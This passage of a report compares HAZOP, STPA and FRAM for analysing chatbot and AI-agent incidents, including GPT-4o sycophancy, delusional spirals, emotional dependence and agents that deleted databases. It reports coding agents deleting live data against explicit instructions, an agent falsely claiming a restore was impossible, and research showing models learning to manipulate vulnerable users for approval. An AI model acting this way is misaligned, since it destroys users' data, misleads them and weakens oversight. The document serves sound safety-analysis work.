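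| D9 | Prompt to return: duration | MORE: prompts keep the user in the app longer than is good for them | The operator counts return visits as success | The chatbot displaces friends or care | A separate measure of reliance among heavy users |
| D10 | Tool call: scope | OTHER THAN: the command reaches a database other than the intended one | Testing and live use share a database, or the agent guesses | Live records vanish | The agent holds no credential for live data |
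| D11 | Tool call: scope | AS WELL AS: the command deletes the backups along with the data | The host keeps both in one volume | Nobody can restore the data quickly | Backups that the agent's credential cannot reach |
| D12 | Tool call: confidence | MORE: the agent reports as certain that a restore is impossible | It has no information about backups | The user does not try one | A backup display that does not depend on the agent |

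These rows were picked out of 154 after the incidents were known, which makes HAZOP look more effective than it is. A real worksheet would also contain rows such as "LESS agreement than the evidence warrants", for users who really are being stalked. It would also have blanks where a guide word doesn't apply, such as REVERSE for the duration of a memory.

Two of the rows are not in the STPA. One is D3, the selective truth that Chandra and colleagues simulated. The guide word PART OF prompts a team to check whether the reply leaves out anything it should include. Without the simulation, a team might have read PART OF as "the answer stops halfway" and moved on, so the guide word makes the finding possible but doesn't guarantee it.

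D8 has a firmer basis. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) explains that ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long for the model to process, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. If a user wrote "let's pretend" at the start of a month-long exchange, this shortening could have removed the only line that marked it as pretence. There is no evidence that this happened in any of the known cases, but an engineer could check the chat logs for it. The STPA did not produce this question.

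### What the design intent is

Every row depends on the table of intents. In a chemical plant, the team takes the intent from the engineering drawings. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). It differs from a drawing in several ways that matter to a HAZOP.

A contractor builds a plant to match the drawing, and an inspector can walk along the pipes and compare. The plant's designers would regard it as unfinished if it still had an unknown number of deviations. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec, but acknowledged in the October 2025 edition that the models in its products did not yet fully match it. OpenAI said the same of the October 2026 edition, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). A HAZOP of ChatGPT therefore starts with an unknown number of deviations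 already present.

The intent can also change in the middle of a conversation. The 2025 edition ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override those at the top, called root. Below them come rules that OpenAI can vary, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's. At the bottom are guidelines, which context alone can override. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

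That is a sensible way to treat adults, but it makes a deviation hard to define. If a user sets up a story in which he is a prophet, a reply that agrees he is one follows the intent. If he later comes to believe it, a reply with exactly the same wording departs from the intent.

OpenAI argued for detailed written defaults on grounds a HAZOP leader would accept. It said that a model could in theory work out its behaviour from general principles, but that doing so on the fly is impractical and makes the model less predictable.

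On 29 October 2026 OpenAI moved some way in the other direction by reorganising the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want.

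For tool calls, "deviation" still largely has a fixed reference. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new edition with the old and finds that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged and that the Spec is still a set of rules for action. One root-level rule is that the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that deleted a volume because it guessed that only a test copy would be affected would plainly break this rule. The PocketOS agent ran on Anthropic's model, so OpenAI's rule did not apply to it. However, OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level, where a user can explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports that the change may make no practical difference.

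The reference for how warm or agreeable ChatGPT should be was already vague and is now vaguer. Applying "MORE warmth than intended" requires knowing roughly how much OpenAI intended. The old style guidance never gave an amount, but a reviewer could at least point to a paragraph about tone. Now that there is less of that guidance, reviewers have to argue about what "care" requires. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed with each other, and many of the deviations a team finds against such a standard will really be disagreements among its own members.

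The new edition also improves on the old in one respect, because OpenAI states more of the purpose behind its instructions, which a HAZOP team needs to know. OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. By that standard, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was a deviation even when its users loved it. OpenAI asks the model to consider how the user might respond to information they lack or to a chance to think again, but forbids it to treat its own prediction as the user's decision. A good friend would do much the same with someone sliding into a delusion.

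A HAZOP team cannot find the line between acceptable and unacceptable replies in OpenAI's Model Spec, and the Spec's examples may not help. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The best remedy is probably for the team to make its own reference. It could collect a few hundred hard conversations, have reviewers settle which replies are acceptable, and count deviations from those. The team would need to date the collection, because OpenAI revises the Spec and the worksheet could otherwise stay in use after the intent it was based on had changed.

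### Harm without a deviation

According to Qi and colleagues, HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. Emotional dependence is the clearest counterexample among the incidents. A user might talk to ChatGPT every night for a year and gradually stop seeing her friends. Each reply is warm, empathetic and helpful, as OpenAI intended in February 2025. The replies make no false claims and profess no love. A team could apply all eleven guide words to any one of them and find no deviation.

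D9 seems to catch this case, but only because the intent in the node table is for a prompt to return to bring the user back for something useful to them. A product manager might more naturally have written "bring the user back". Under that intent, a user who returns every night would count as a success, and the team would be more likely to record LESS, a user who drifts away, as the problem.

The October 2026 values offer a way round this problem. Newsroom America summarises OpenAI's account of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If a team adopts that as the intent, it can use the guide word LESS to identify the case of a woman who can no longer make a decision without the chatbot, because she has less agency. This is the strongest reason to think that values can work better than rules as the intent in HAZOP. But OpenAI published these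 values more than a year after the first protests over GPT-4o, and nobody can judge a user's agency from a single reply.

Data loss raises a different question, which is whose intent counts. D10 records the command as reaching a database other than the intended one. Lemkin did not intend it to touch his live records, but Replit's design at the time had only one database, so the command went where the system was built to send it. A team inside Replit that took the intent from its own architecture would have found no deviation there, while a team that took it from the customer would have found the fault the first time it applied OTHER THAN. In a chemical plant, the company that runs the process usually decides what it is for, so the question seldom comes up. A chatbot or coding agent has a developer, an operator and a user, who may want different things from the same command.

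### Two teams at a container terminal

Published comparisons of HAZOP and STPA cover process plants, railways and, in one case, an autonomous machine. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, studied driverless carriers that move containers around a port on the same roads as trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers at VTT, a Finnish research institute, did an STPA, and two others did a HAZOP. The two teams agreed beforehand on how to define the system and how much detail to include, and took about the same time.

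The two teams found mostly similar scenarios. Many of the new dangers involved late or out-of-order commands, and both methods have prompts for those. HAZOP lets a team add guide words, which might have been an advantage with a new kind of machine, but the HAZOP team added none.

The differences Heikkilä and colleagues report between HAZOP and STPA closely fit the chatbot worksheet. HAZOP doesn't help a team find faults in the intended function. STPA makes the analyst ask whether feedback confirms that a command took effect, which a HAZOP team may overlook, and it ties every scenario to a context. But they also found that STPA required participants to understand the method much more deeply, that its wordy documents sometimes hindered group work, and that it was hard to tell whether its control diagram was complete.

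The researchers declined to say whether one method could replace the other, which seems right given the study's design. The findings rest on participants' impressions, not on a count of scenarios, and the teams exchanged some ideas at the start. The machine was only a concept and had no accident history, so the comparison cannot show which method predicts accidents.

### Level of match

The comparison on the chatbot incidents is weaker than VTT's in one respect because the two analyses are not independent. The HAZOP worksheet came after the STPA and reuses several of its safeguards. The scores below allow for this where it matters.

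| Incident | STPA | HAZOP | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 update | 4, probably | 3 | No node covers the trial that cleared the update |
| Long delusional spirals | 3, mostly | 3, mostly | PART OF adds two scenarios, but neither method has a proven remedy |
| Emotional dependence | 3 | 3 or nothing | The result turns on the intent for prompts to return |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o | 3, mostly, after a late addition | 2 | NO leads straight to it, but not to why the operator expected little harm |
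| Replit | 4 | 4 | None, if the team takes the user's intent |
| PocketOS | 4 | 4 | None |

The April update shows how the lack of a node for the release can weaken a HAZOP. D1 names the deviation and its cause, and the safeguard in that row would probably have blocked the release. But that safeguard comes from the STPA, where the analyst had followed the operator's feedback. A HAZOP team would have entered "trial with real users" as an existing safeguard for D1, and might well have been satisfied with it. Adding a release node, similar to Qi and colleagues' middle level, would give the team a chance to ask what the trial leaves out.

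The withdrawal of GPT-4o is the only incident that is easier to find with HAZOP than with STPA. The STPA covered it only with a fourth hazard, added after the protests. NO is the first guide word on the HAZOP list, so every team asks what happens when the flow stops. With a chatbot, most teams would have answered that the user is annoyed and tries again later. To get further, they would have had to ask which users would be hurt, and Replika's users had already given an answer in 2023.

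The data-loss scores are the least likely to reflect hindsight. In Guiochet's 2016 table, the generic meaning of OTHER THAN for a message is "Message sent to wrong object", and AS WELL AS means that the message goes to both the correct object and an incorrect one. An analyst who applied that table to "delete" without knowing anything about either company would have written something close to D10. D11 also requires knowing that the host stored the backups beside the data.

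Unlike STPA, HAZOP needed no control diagram, and somebody who understands databases could follow the worksheet without training. Heikkilä and colleagues also found that people could understand HAZOP's idea of deviations without training. This is a good reason for a small company with a coding agent and a free afternoon to start with the tool-call rows. A company worried about how its chatbot affects people over months would get much less from an afternoon of HAZOP, unless it first decided how it wants the chatbot to benefit them over that time.

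## What analyses written before the incidents listed

The worksheets so far have a weakness because their author already knew what had happened. Documents written about these risks before April 2025 are a fairer test, although most of them used no formal method. OpenAI released the sycophantic update on 24 April 2025. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database that July, OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August, and PocketOS lost its data in April 2026. Delusions and dependence have no comparable date, but the first puzzling emails reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, so a document written after that is not much of a forecast of either.

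Even analyses written before the incidents are read with some hindsight, because anyone who knows the incidents will pick out the warnings that fit them and pass over the ones that did not come true.

### An STPA from January 2024

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) applies STPA to a program that answers questions about military planning orders, each more than 100 pages long. The program finds relevant records, and a language model writes the answer. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is a wrong answer. The slides, dated 17 January 2024, list 17 unsafe control actions, including "LLM provides non-factual response" and "Human does not provide oversight of system outputs".

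None of the 17 matches any of the incidents. This is partly understandable, because a program that only answers questions can't delete a database, and staff officers who use it to look up a paragraph are unlikely to become emotionally attached to it. None of the three systems that Rismani and colleagues analysed with PHASE in the same year was conversational either.

The form of Schulker's list is more worrying than its scope. Leveson and Thomas require every unsafe control action to include its context, but most of his entries have none. For example, "LLM provides non-factual response" covers both a planner with a map and someone who has not slept for three days. The list also has no entry of the fourth type, an action that stops too soon or goes on too long. Six of the 17 entries in the reconstructed STPAs are of that type, and five of them concern delusions or dependence. A team that had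 copied this published example for ChatGPT would have started without the type that matters most in a long conversation.

Schulker compared each unsafe control action with the kinds of metrics that researchers use to evaluate language models, to find the actions nobody could measure. He found nothing in the research literature that helped with the information-security entries. The same step would have helped OpenAI a great deal, because a table of its behaviour rules and their metrics in early 2025 would have listed none for sycophancy.

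### The GPT-4o system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, describes the company's pre-release tests of the model and includes a section on emotional reliance. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but wanted to know how the effects might develop over longer periods. It wrote that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but possibly harm healthy relationships. It also recognised that the ability to complete tasks and remember details about users makes a model a compelling product but could also cause "over-reliance and dependence".

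This passage describes H2 almost exactly a year before OpenAI withdrew the model and users protested. It begins a causal scenario, in which the features that make the product good also make dependence likely. It leaves out the operator's half of that scenario, in which dependent users appear as satisfied ones in the company's usage figures. OpenAI proposed to "further study the potential for emotional reliance".

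The warning was also in a part of the card that could not affect the release. OpenAI had committed not to deploy a model that scored "high" in any of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. The card covered emotional reliance under societal impacts, a section that was not scored.

The persuasion category came closest to delusions. Outside testers had prompted the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories, and some worried that these would be more persuasive when spoken aloud. In response, OpenAI cited its persuasion tests, which used GPT-4o articles and chatbots to try to shift people's opinions on political topics. The AI did better than professional human writers in three of twelve instances, enough for a borderline "medium" rating. But these tests measure whether a model can move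 people towards a position the tester has chosen. A sycophantic model pushes people further in the direction they were already going, so it could score low on persuasion while confirming users' delusions.

### MITRE's list of chatbot risks

In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, Stanley and Lettie (2024) selected 52 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, in which a chatbot's output had caused harm or could have. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They sorted the problems into ten categories, matched them with 30 safeguards, and called the result LILAC (List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots).

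One category is "Forms emotional bonds", in which a chatbot "elicits emotional or social dependence". Three of its subdivisions bear on the later incidents:

- **Affirms destructive thoughts and actions.** In 2021 a Replika chatbot affirmed a man's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and he climbed the walls of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. In 2023 a Belgian man took his own life after a chatbot had encouraged him to.
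- **Then violates those bonds.** In early 2023 Replika's companions suddenly began to forget shared memories and reject their users' advances.
- **Over-reliance/addiction.** The database had no incident of this kind, so Stanley and Lettie added it on the strength of a Reddit post.

The entry on destructive thoughts covers the severe end of H1, although a destructive thought need not be a false belief. The entry on violated bonds was written eleven months before the withdrawal of GPT-4o and matches it in nearly every respect. Stanley and Lettie also note that most news reports about users' wellbeing assumed harm without firm evidence, and that this Replika incident was an exception. The reconstructed STPA included H4, the loss of a service that a user relies on, only after the protests, whereas a team that had read LILAC would have included it from the start.

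LILAC is much weaker on safeguards. Stanley and Lettie made a grid of the ten categories against seven points at which a safeguard could act, and filled a cell if they found an example or could explain how a safeguard might help. For emotional bonds they listed disclaimers, age checks, limits on session time, output filters and a few others. They left three cells blank: matching queries to preapproved answers, testing and configuring the model, and human review of its replies. Some other categories also lack preapproved answers, but all of them have safeguards for testing and human review. So they recommended having people try to break a chatbot that might agree to sell a car for a dollar, but not one that might make its users dependent. Every safeguard they listed for emotional bonds also acts on the user, the app or the conversation, whereas at Replika the company itself had changed the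 product.

### Sycophancy before April 2025

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) described the cause of the April update incident five months earlier. Language models trained on thumbs-up-style feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when that won approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else.

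This is a level 3 match for the way the update came about, because it identifies user approval as the faulty signal. The match is imperfect because GPT-4o flattered everybody, not only vulnerable users, which is why OpenAI noticed within days. A model that misbehaved only with vulnerable users would be much harder to catch. If one person in fifty is vulnerable, a panel of 30 testers picked at random has a 55% chance of including none of them. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what this kind of training can produce but not how far OpenAI's training did the same.

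By then sycophancy was familiar enough for OpenAI to give it a heading in the Model Spec. The edition of 12 February 2025 tells the model not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, and says that "the factual aspects of the assistant's response should not differ" with the phrasing of the question. This rule is close to the constraint on selective truth that the STPA of delusions lacked until the simulation by Chandra and colleagues supplied it, and testers could have checked whether the model followed it in February 2025. The Model Spec also gives the model's own earlier messages no authority and tells the model not to let them affect how it interprets higher-ranking rules. Mehta and colleagues later found that such messages were the strongest influence on a chatbot that endorsed delusions.

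Other parts of the same edition left gaps. Users could switch off the rule against sycophancy, which was a default. The model was not supposed to impose an objective point of view in role-play, and some of the conversations that ended in delusion seem to have begun as role-play. The rule against confident claims to be conscious was a guideline, so context alone could override it.

The advice on mental health is the most awkward passage in hindsight. It covers suicide and eating disorders but not delusions or dependence, and it says that the model "should never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI evidently had a good reason, which was to stop the model from abandoning someone in despair. But for a user many hours into a delusion, or one who has given up her friends for the chatbot, the same instruction comes close to requiring U5 and U9, the unsafe control actions in which the service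 keeps the user talking for too long. An analyst who listed both hazards would have quickly seen the conflict, as with the train doors in a fire.

OpenAI reissued the Spec on 11 April 2025, thirteen days before it released the update.

### Agents that can delete things

The February edition of the Spec also warns about data loss, using the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Elsewhere it warns that a wrong assumption can lead to actions that are difficult to reverse. The warning about data loss came five months before the Replit incident and is a level 2 match because it gives both the action and the context that makes it unsafe.

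OpenAI's analysis goes no further because every remedy relies on the agent. The model should follow the ranking of instructions, notice which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when unsure. The PocketOS agent made roughly the mistake OpenAI anticipated when it assumed that its deletion would affect only the test environment. Replit's agent had far less reason to misunderstand, since Lemkin had told it eleven times to change nothing.

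Replit itself published the best warning when it announced, in May 2025, the separate databases that would have prevented the deletion two months later. Before PocketOS lost its data, Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, which was half of the remedy in that case.

LILAC has no category for lost data. The nearest is "performative utterances", in which a chatbot makes a deal or takes some other consequential action that its operator did not intend. This does not count as a match here because the examples are about promises, although the definition could arguably cover a deleted database.

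### Reliance in a 2025 case study

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) presents an STPA, done with MITRE, of systems in which a language model answers from a collection of documents. The slides date from September 2025, after the April update, the Replit deletion and the first withdrawal of GPT-4o, but before the second withdrawal and the PocketOS deletion.

One of their six main hazard scenarios, "User is over- or under-reliant on system", concerns how far users trust the system's answers, not emotional dependence. The questions attached to it cover whether a person must review the output, whether staff might lose their skills, and what might stop people from adopting the system. Trust in a chatbot's answers and affection for it can each occur without the other. Someone who believes a chatbot's confirmation of a delusion is over-reliant in their sense, but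 this had already happened by September 2025, so it was no longer a forecast.

The earlier analyses nearly covered the PocketOS incident. They include the question of what access the system has to other systems on the network, which somebody needed to ask about Cursor's agent and Railway. But they apply it only to malicious users, and nobody at PocketOS acted maliciously.

Charnetzki and Pomales write that finding a reasonably complete set of hazards from scratch was "very difficult and time consuming", even for experts. So they took their hazards from published work, including a list by NIST, the US standards agency, and used STPA to arrange them. That is sensible, but an analysis that starts from published lists will tend to miss the hazards those lists leave out.

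### The matches side by side

The table gives the highest level each document reaches for each class of incident. A dash means no match, and "too late" means the harm had already begun.

| Document | Date | Delusions | Dependence | Withdrawal of GPT-4o | Data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulker | January 2024 | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, system card | August 2024 | – | 1 | – | – |
| Stanley and Lettie | September 2024 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
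| Williams and Carroll | November 2024 | 3, for the April update | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | February 2025 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Replit's post on separate databases | May 2025 | Too late | Too late | – | 4, for Replit |
| Charnetzki and Pomales | September 2025 | Too late | Too late | – | – |

The Spec gets a 2 for delusions even though it contains a good rule, because an untested rule would not have blocked the release. The system card gets no points for delusions because the testers worried that people could make the model produce conspiracy theories, not that it would agree with someone who already believed one.

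The two formal STPAs score worst, but this is weak evidence against the method because both analysed systems for military or intelligence staff. Still, using STPA on a language model did not guarantee finding these harms.

### Why the warnings changed so little

A hazard can go unaddressed because nobody identifies it, because nobody is responsible for dealing with it, or because the person responsible cannot measure it or delay a release. Based on the record, the reason appears to differ between incidents.

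OpenAI foresaw the risk of sycophancy before the April update. It had named the problem, written a rule against it and discussed the risk internally, but it had no release test for sycophancy and overrode the testers who felt uneasy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts this with the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement". After the rollback, OpenAI promised more evaluations based on the Model Spec, which was the obvious fix.

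A single average rate of sycophancy would probably not be enough, judging by Anthropic figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In 2026 Anthropic used a classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

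Long delusional spirals are the closest case to a hazard that the developer had not named. Warnings about chatbots and psychosis existed before April 2025, but OpenAI's rules covered agreement in general and did not mention users who were losing touch with reality. Researchers were also slow to measure the problem. In August 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counted seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual and only one that tested chatbots.

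Researchers were responsible for dependence as a named hazard, and they could measure it, as they had in the four-week trial. But OpenAI admitted that their work was not yet part of the release process, so they had no formal way to stop a release because of dependence.

Before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the warning came from outside the company and concerned another company's product. OpenAI had to bring the model back within days, which suggests that nobody there had the job of asking who the withdrawal would hurt. In one of the two data-loss cases, Replit knew the hazard and its remedy but kept offering the shared database while it worked on the separation. In the other, at PocketOS, none of the four companies involved was responsible for the whole route from a stray token to a volume that also held the backups.

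A formal STPA would have added most where nobody owned the hazard, because every unsafe control action has to name a controller. OpenAI's intention to study emotional reliance did not oblige any particular person to act. U10 restates it as an unsafe control action in which the operator keeps a feature that makes people withdraw from others. This gives the operator a duty and raises the question of what the operator can see. Stanley and Lettie describe the chatbot as violating the bond. A control diagram would have shown that the company violated it, and therefore who should give notice. At PocketOS, a diagram would have connected the parts that no single company could see, though it is hard to say which of the four companies would have drawn it.

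Such an analysis would have added less where someone was already responsible for the problem. OpenAI needed a sycophancy test in April 2025, and Replit needed to finish separating its databases. For the long delusional spirals, an analysis would have helped only if somebody had listed the user's grip on reality as a context. Neither Schulker nor Charnetzki and Pomales did so, and they had little reason to for the systems they were analysing.

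## Where open-ended language strains both methods

A team that had listed the user's grip on reality as a context in early 2025 would still have had trouble using it. Engineers developed STPA and HAZOP for equipment with a limited set of commands and conditions that instruments can measure. A chatbot sends free text to users whose state it can only infer, and people disagree about which of its effects are harmful.

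### Replies as control actions

The train door controller in *An STPA Primer* can send four commands. A chatbot's main command is to reply, and a reply can contain anything. Applying STPA's four types of unsafe control action to "reply" gives entries such as "the model replies when the user is losing contact with reality", which covers good replies as well as bad ones. Analysts can't solve this by listing every possible reply, because there are too many.

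Designers of household robots have a similar problem. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual hazard analysis for robots starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "lift" and "navigate", but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such list. The program described in the paper breaks each instruction into elements and looks up their physical attributes. For an instruction to deliver hot soup while a child is playing, these include the child's sudden, unpredictable movements and the soup's need for a steady grip. A language model then works out how the attributes interact. The child could run in front of the robot, causing an emergency stop that spills the soup and scalds the child. The resulting requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

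Chen and colleagues used this method to turn 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. Human and AI judges preferred these to the output of two simpler prompting methods, but the study did not compare the scenarios with real accidents.

For a chatbot, the equivalent is to sort replies by *speech act*, what a speaker does by saying something, such as affirming a claim, disputing it or referring someone to a doctor. STPA allows this grouping. The *Primer* recommends treating "pilots execute passing maneuver" as one control action before looking at each entry the pilots make in the autopilot. The reconstructed STPA of delusions already grouped replies this way, with affirming in U1, urging in U2 and disputing in U3. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scores conversations on 13 dimensions, some of which could also serve as speech acts, including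 playing along with delusions, fuelling cycles of reassurance and glorifying risky states. Checking ten to fifteen speech acts against the four types would give a team 40 to 60 entries to consider.

Classifying replies by speech act handles their unlimited number well, but some harms still get through. One reply can sympathise with a user, affirm her delusion and suggest a doctor. Selective truth is harder to catch because giving true information looks safe. Some dimensions of the clinical framework also matter only through context, intensity and repetition over many turns. Analysing replies as speech acts therefore shifts most of the difficulty from the command to its context.

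### Tables with 59,049 rows

If a process model has *n* variables with *k* possible values each, the full context table has *k*ⁿ rows. A modest process model for a chatbot might have ten variables. Seven would describe the user's beliefs, certainty, sleep, contact with other people, history of illness, closeness to acting, and whether they think the conversation is a story. The other three would be the evidence for the user's claim, the length of the conversation, and what the chatbot has already agreed to. With three values each, the table has 3¹⁰ (59,049) rows.

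| Command | Variables | Full table | After simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold "open doors" on a train | 4, with two values each | 16 rows | 6 rows |
| A command in EPRI's emergency pump | 5 | 108 rows | About 7 rows |
| Affirm a user's claim (hypothetical) | 10, with three values each | 59,049 rows | 27 rows, if the seven user variables do not matter |

At one minute per row, an analyst would need about 25 working weeks to review all 59,049 rows for a single speech act, and an eleventh variable would triple that time.

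The *Primer* calls the full table a "brute-force" approach and suggests several ways to reduce it. An analyst can merge variables, as in the train table, which has a single "emergency" column because fire, smoke and toxic gas all require an evacuation. The analyst can also write rules. For example, the rule that opening the doors of a moving train is always hazardous covers eight rows. Software can check whether the rules conflict or leave any rows uncovered.

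For a chatbot, the most useful rules ignore the user's state. The constraint proposed for U1, that the model must never present an unverified claim as true, removes the seven user variables from the table and leaves 27 rows. This does not work for every speech act. The table for referrals has to keep the user variables, because a chatbot should not tell everybody to see a doctor after every message.

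Analysts could also examine only small combinations, as Chen and colleagues do with up to three risk factors at a time. Ten variables with three values each have 405 possible pairs of values and 3,240 triples, and an analyst could review the pairs in a day. Stopping at three would miss any harm that needs four conditions at once. The PocketOS deletion arguably needed four: a stray token, the token's full powers, backups in the same volume as the data, and an agent that guessed wrong. But a good engineer would have objected to several of these conditions individually.

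The number of rows is therefore less of a problem than choosing the values. *FSTPA-I*, a formal version of the search for unsafe control actions, covers only systems whose variables take a finite set of values. The *Primer* adds that the values must cover every possibility, and that "open" and "closed" leave out a door that is partly open. Similarly, "pretending" and "sincere" leave out a user who began a story and now half believes it. Some of the people in the chat logs seem to have passed through that state, and nobody knows how many values would describe it adequately.

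### A context that nobody can observe

According to the *Primer*, a controller cannot make safe decisions unless it can tell safe contexts from unsafe ones. A train has speed sensors for this, but a chatbot has mainly the user's words. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write much the same thing while one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to correction. The patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, and someone whose speech is chaotic and bizarre may be no danger to anyone.

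The argument rests on clinical experience, not on an experiment, but it fits the chat logs in which role-play drifted into belief.

An engineer would naturally add a sensor. Morrin suggests that researchers ask people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, and then find out how they slept and what they did. He also wants clinicians to report suspected cases and, with patients' consent, to link transcripts to health records. This would make research much better, but the questions would work less well as a live safeguard, because a user who thinks the chatbot has told him a secret might hide how certain he is.

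Engineers who cannot trust a sensor often fall back on a safe state. If a train controller cannot detect whether the train has stopped, it can keep the doors shut and alert staff. No one has established what the safe state of a chatbot conversation is. Ending the conversation is the obvious candidate, but Morrin points to evidence from other fields that abrupt endings can do harm. Patients whose psychotherapy ends prematurely tend to do worse, and callers to crisis lines often improve while somebody stays in contact with them. He accepts that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Still, a company cannot assume that ending a conversation with a frightened user is the cautious option.

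A constraint that ignores the user's state can deal with false claims, but neither STPA nor HAZOP can supply one that deals with dependence on a chatbot. Whether a warm reply is harmful depends on the user's circumstances, such as whether they still have friends to call.

### Constraints that become rates

Engineers can build a door that will not open while the train is moving, but they cannot yet build a language model that never endorses a false belief. They have to measure how often it does, so the constraint becomes a rate, such as "the model endorses an unsupported claim in fewer than one reply in 1,000".

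Testing such a constraint takes many trials. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent tests is 0.999ᴺ, which falls below 5% only after about 3,000 tests. To show the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble what users write.

A failure rate per reply is also a poor measure of the risk in a long conversation. At one failure in 1,000 replies, a conversation with 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one, if the failures are independent. The failures are probably not independent, because in the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, one delusional message from a chatbot made the next more likely. They would then cluster in a few very bad conversations, and the average rate would not show how badly those users were doing.

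Test length matters for the same reason. Morrin describes a test, published by OpenAI in October 2025, of conversations about suicide and self-harm lasting up to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. A constraint that held for one version would have given users little evidence about the other, although both had the same name. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) states that nobody had systematically measured psychological safety across generations of models. Benchmarks such as DelusionEval have begun to measure it for delusions.

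Engineers have long accepted failure rates for hardware, so hazard analysis can still be useful when a chatbot's failures can only be limited to a certain rate. The analysis still identifies what to measure and who must act on a bad result. A usable constraint would state the maximum failure rate, the conversation length, the model version and who can stop the release. HAZOP can make a similar change by reading the guide word MORE as "more often than we accept".

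This difficulty is manageable but expensive, and each new version needs fresh tests. Morrin notes that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as a test once developers have trained on it, so testers would need to keep some conversations private and write new ones regularly. A developer also has to choose an acceptable failure rate. If a million conversations a day touch on a possible delusion, even a rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day.

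### Harm without a triggering event

An investigator of emotional dependence may find no moment at which anything went wrong, which rules out older methods that assume a clear triggering event. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set aside fault trees and event trees for this reason when studying another gradual risk. They also rejected HAZOP, partly because it needs a clear design intent. They then applied STPA alongside the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel developed to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident.

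A FRAM analyst describes each activity in a system by up to six aspects: its input, output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it, and its time limits. The output of one activity feeds an aspect of another. The analyst then asks what happens when several activities are at the poor end of their acceptable range at the same time.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and FRAM to an AI coding agent used inside the company that developed it. With STPA, they found scenarios in which a control action comes too late because a warning is delayed or a decision takes too long. With FRAM, they found drift, in which changes that are each reasonable on their own all weaken the controls. Exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review rules stay the same while the amount of code to review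 grows.

They concluded that the methods complement each other and suggested running STPA before FRAM. This is plausible, but their evidence is limited. They worked from public documents, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. FRAM also assumes that technology varies little, an assumption they had to override for an AI agent. They did not check either list against incidents.

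A FRAM of emotional dependence might cover a user seeking comfort, a chatbot replying and a friend keeping in touch. The user has a bad month, an update makes the chatbot slightly warmer, and the friend is slow to answer messages. The user talks to the chatbot more and writes to the friend less, so the friend stops calling. Nobody has issued an unsafe command or departed from a design. This account describes dependence more naturally than U7 to U10 do, but it requires information about the friend that the operator doesn't have.

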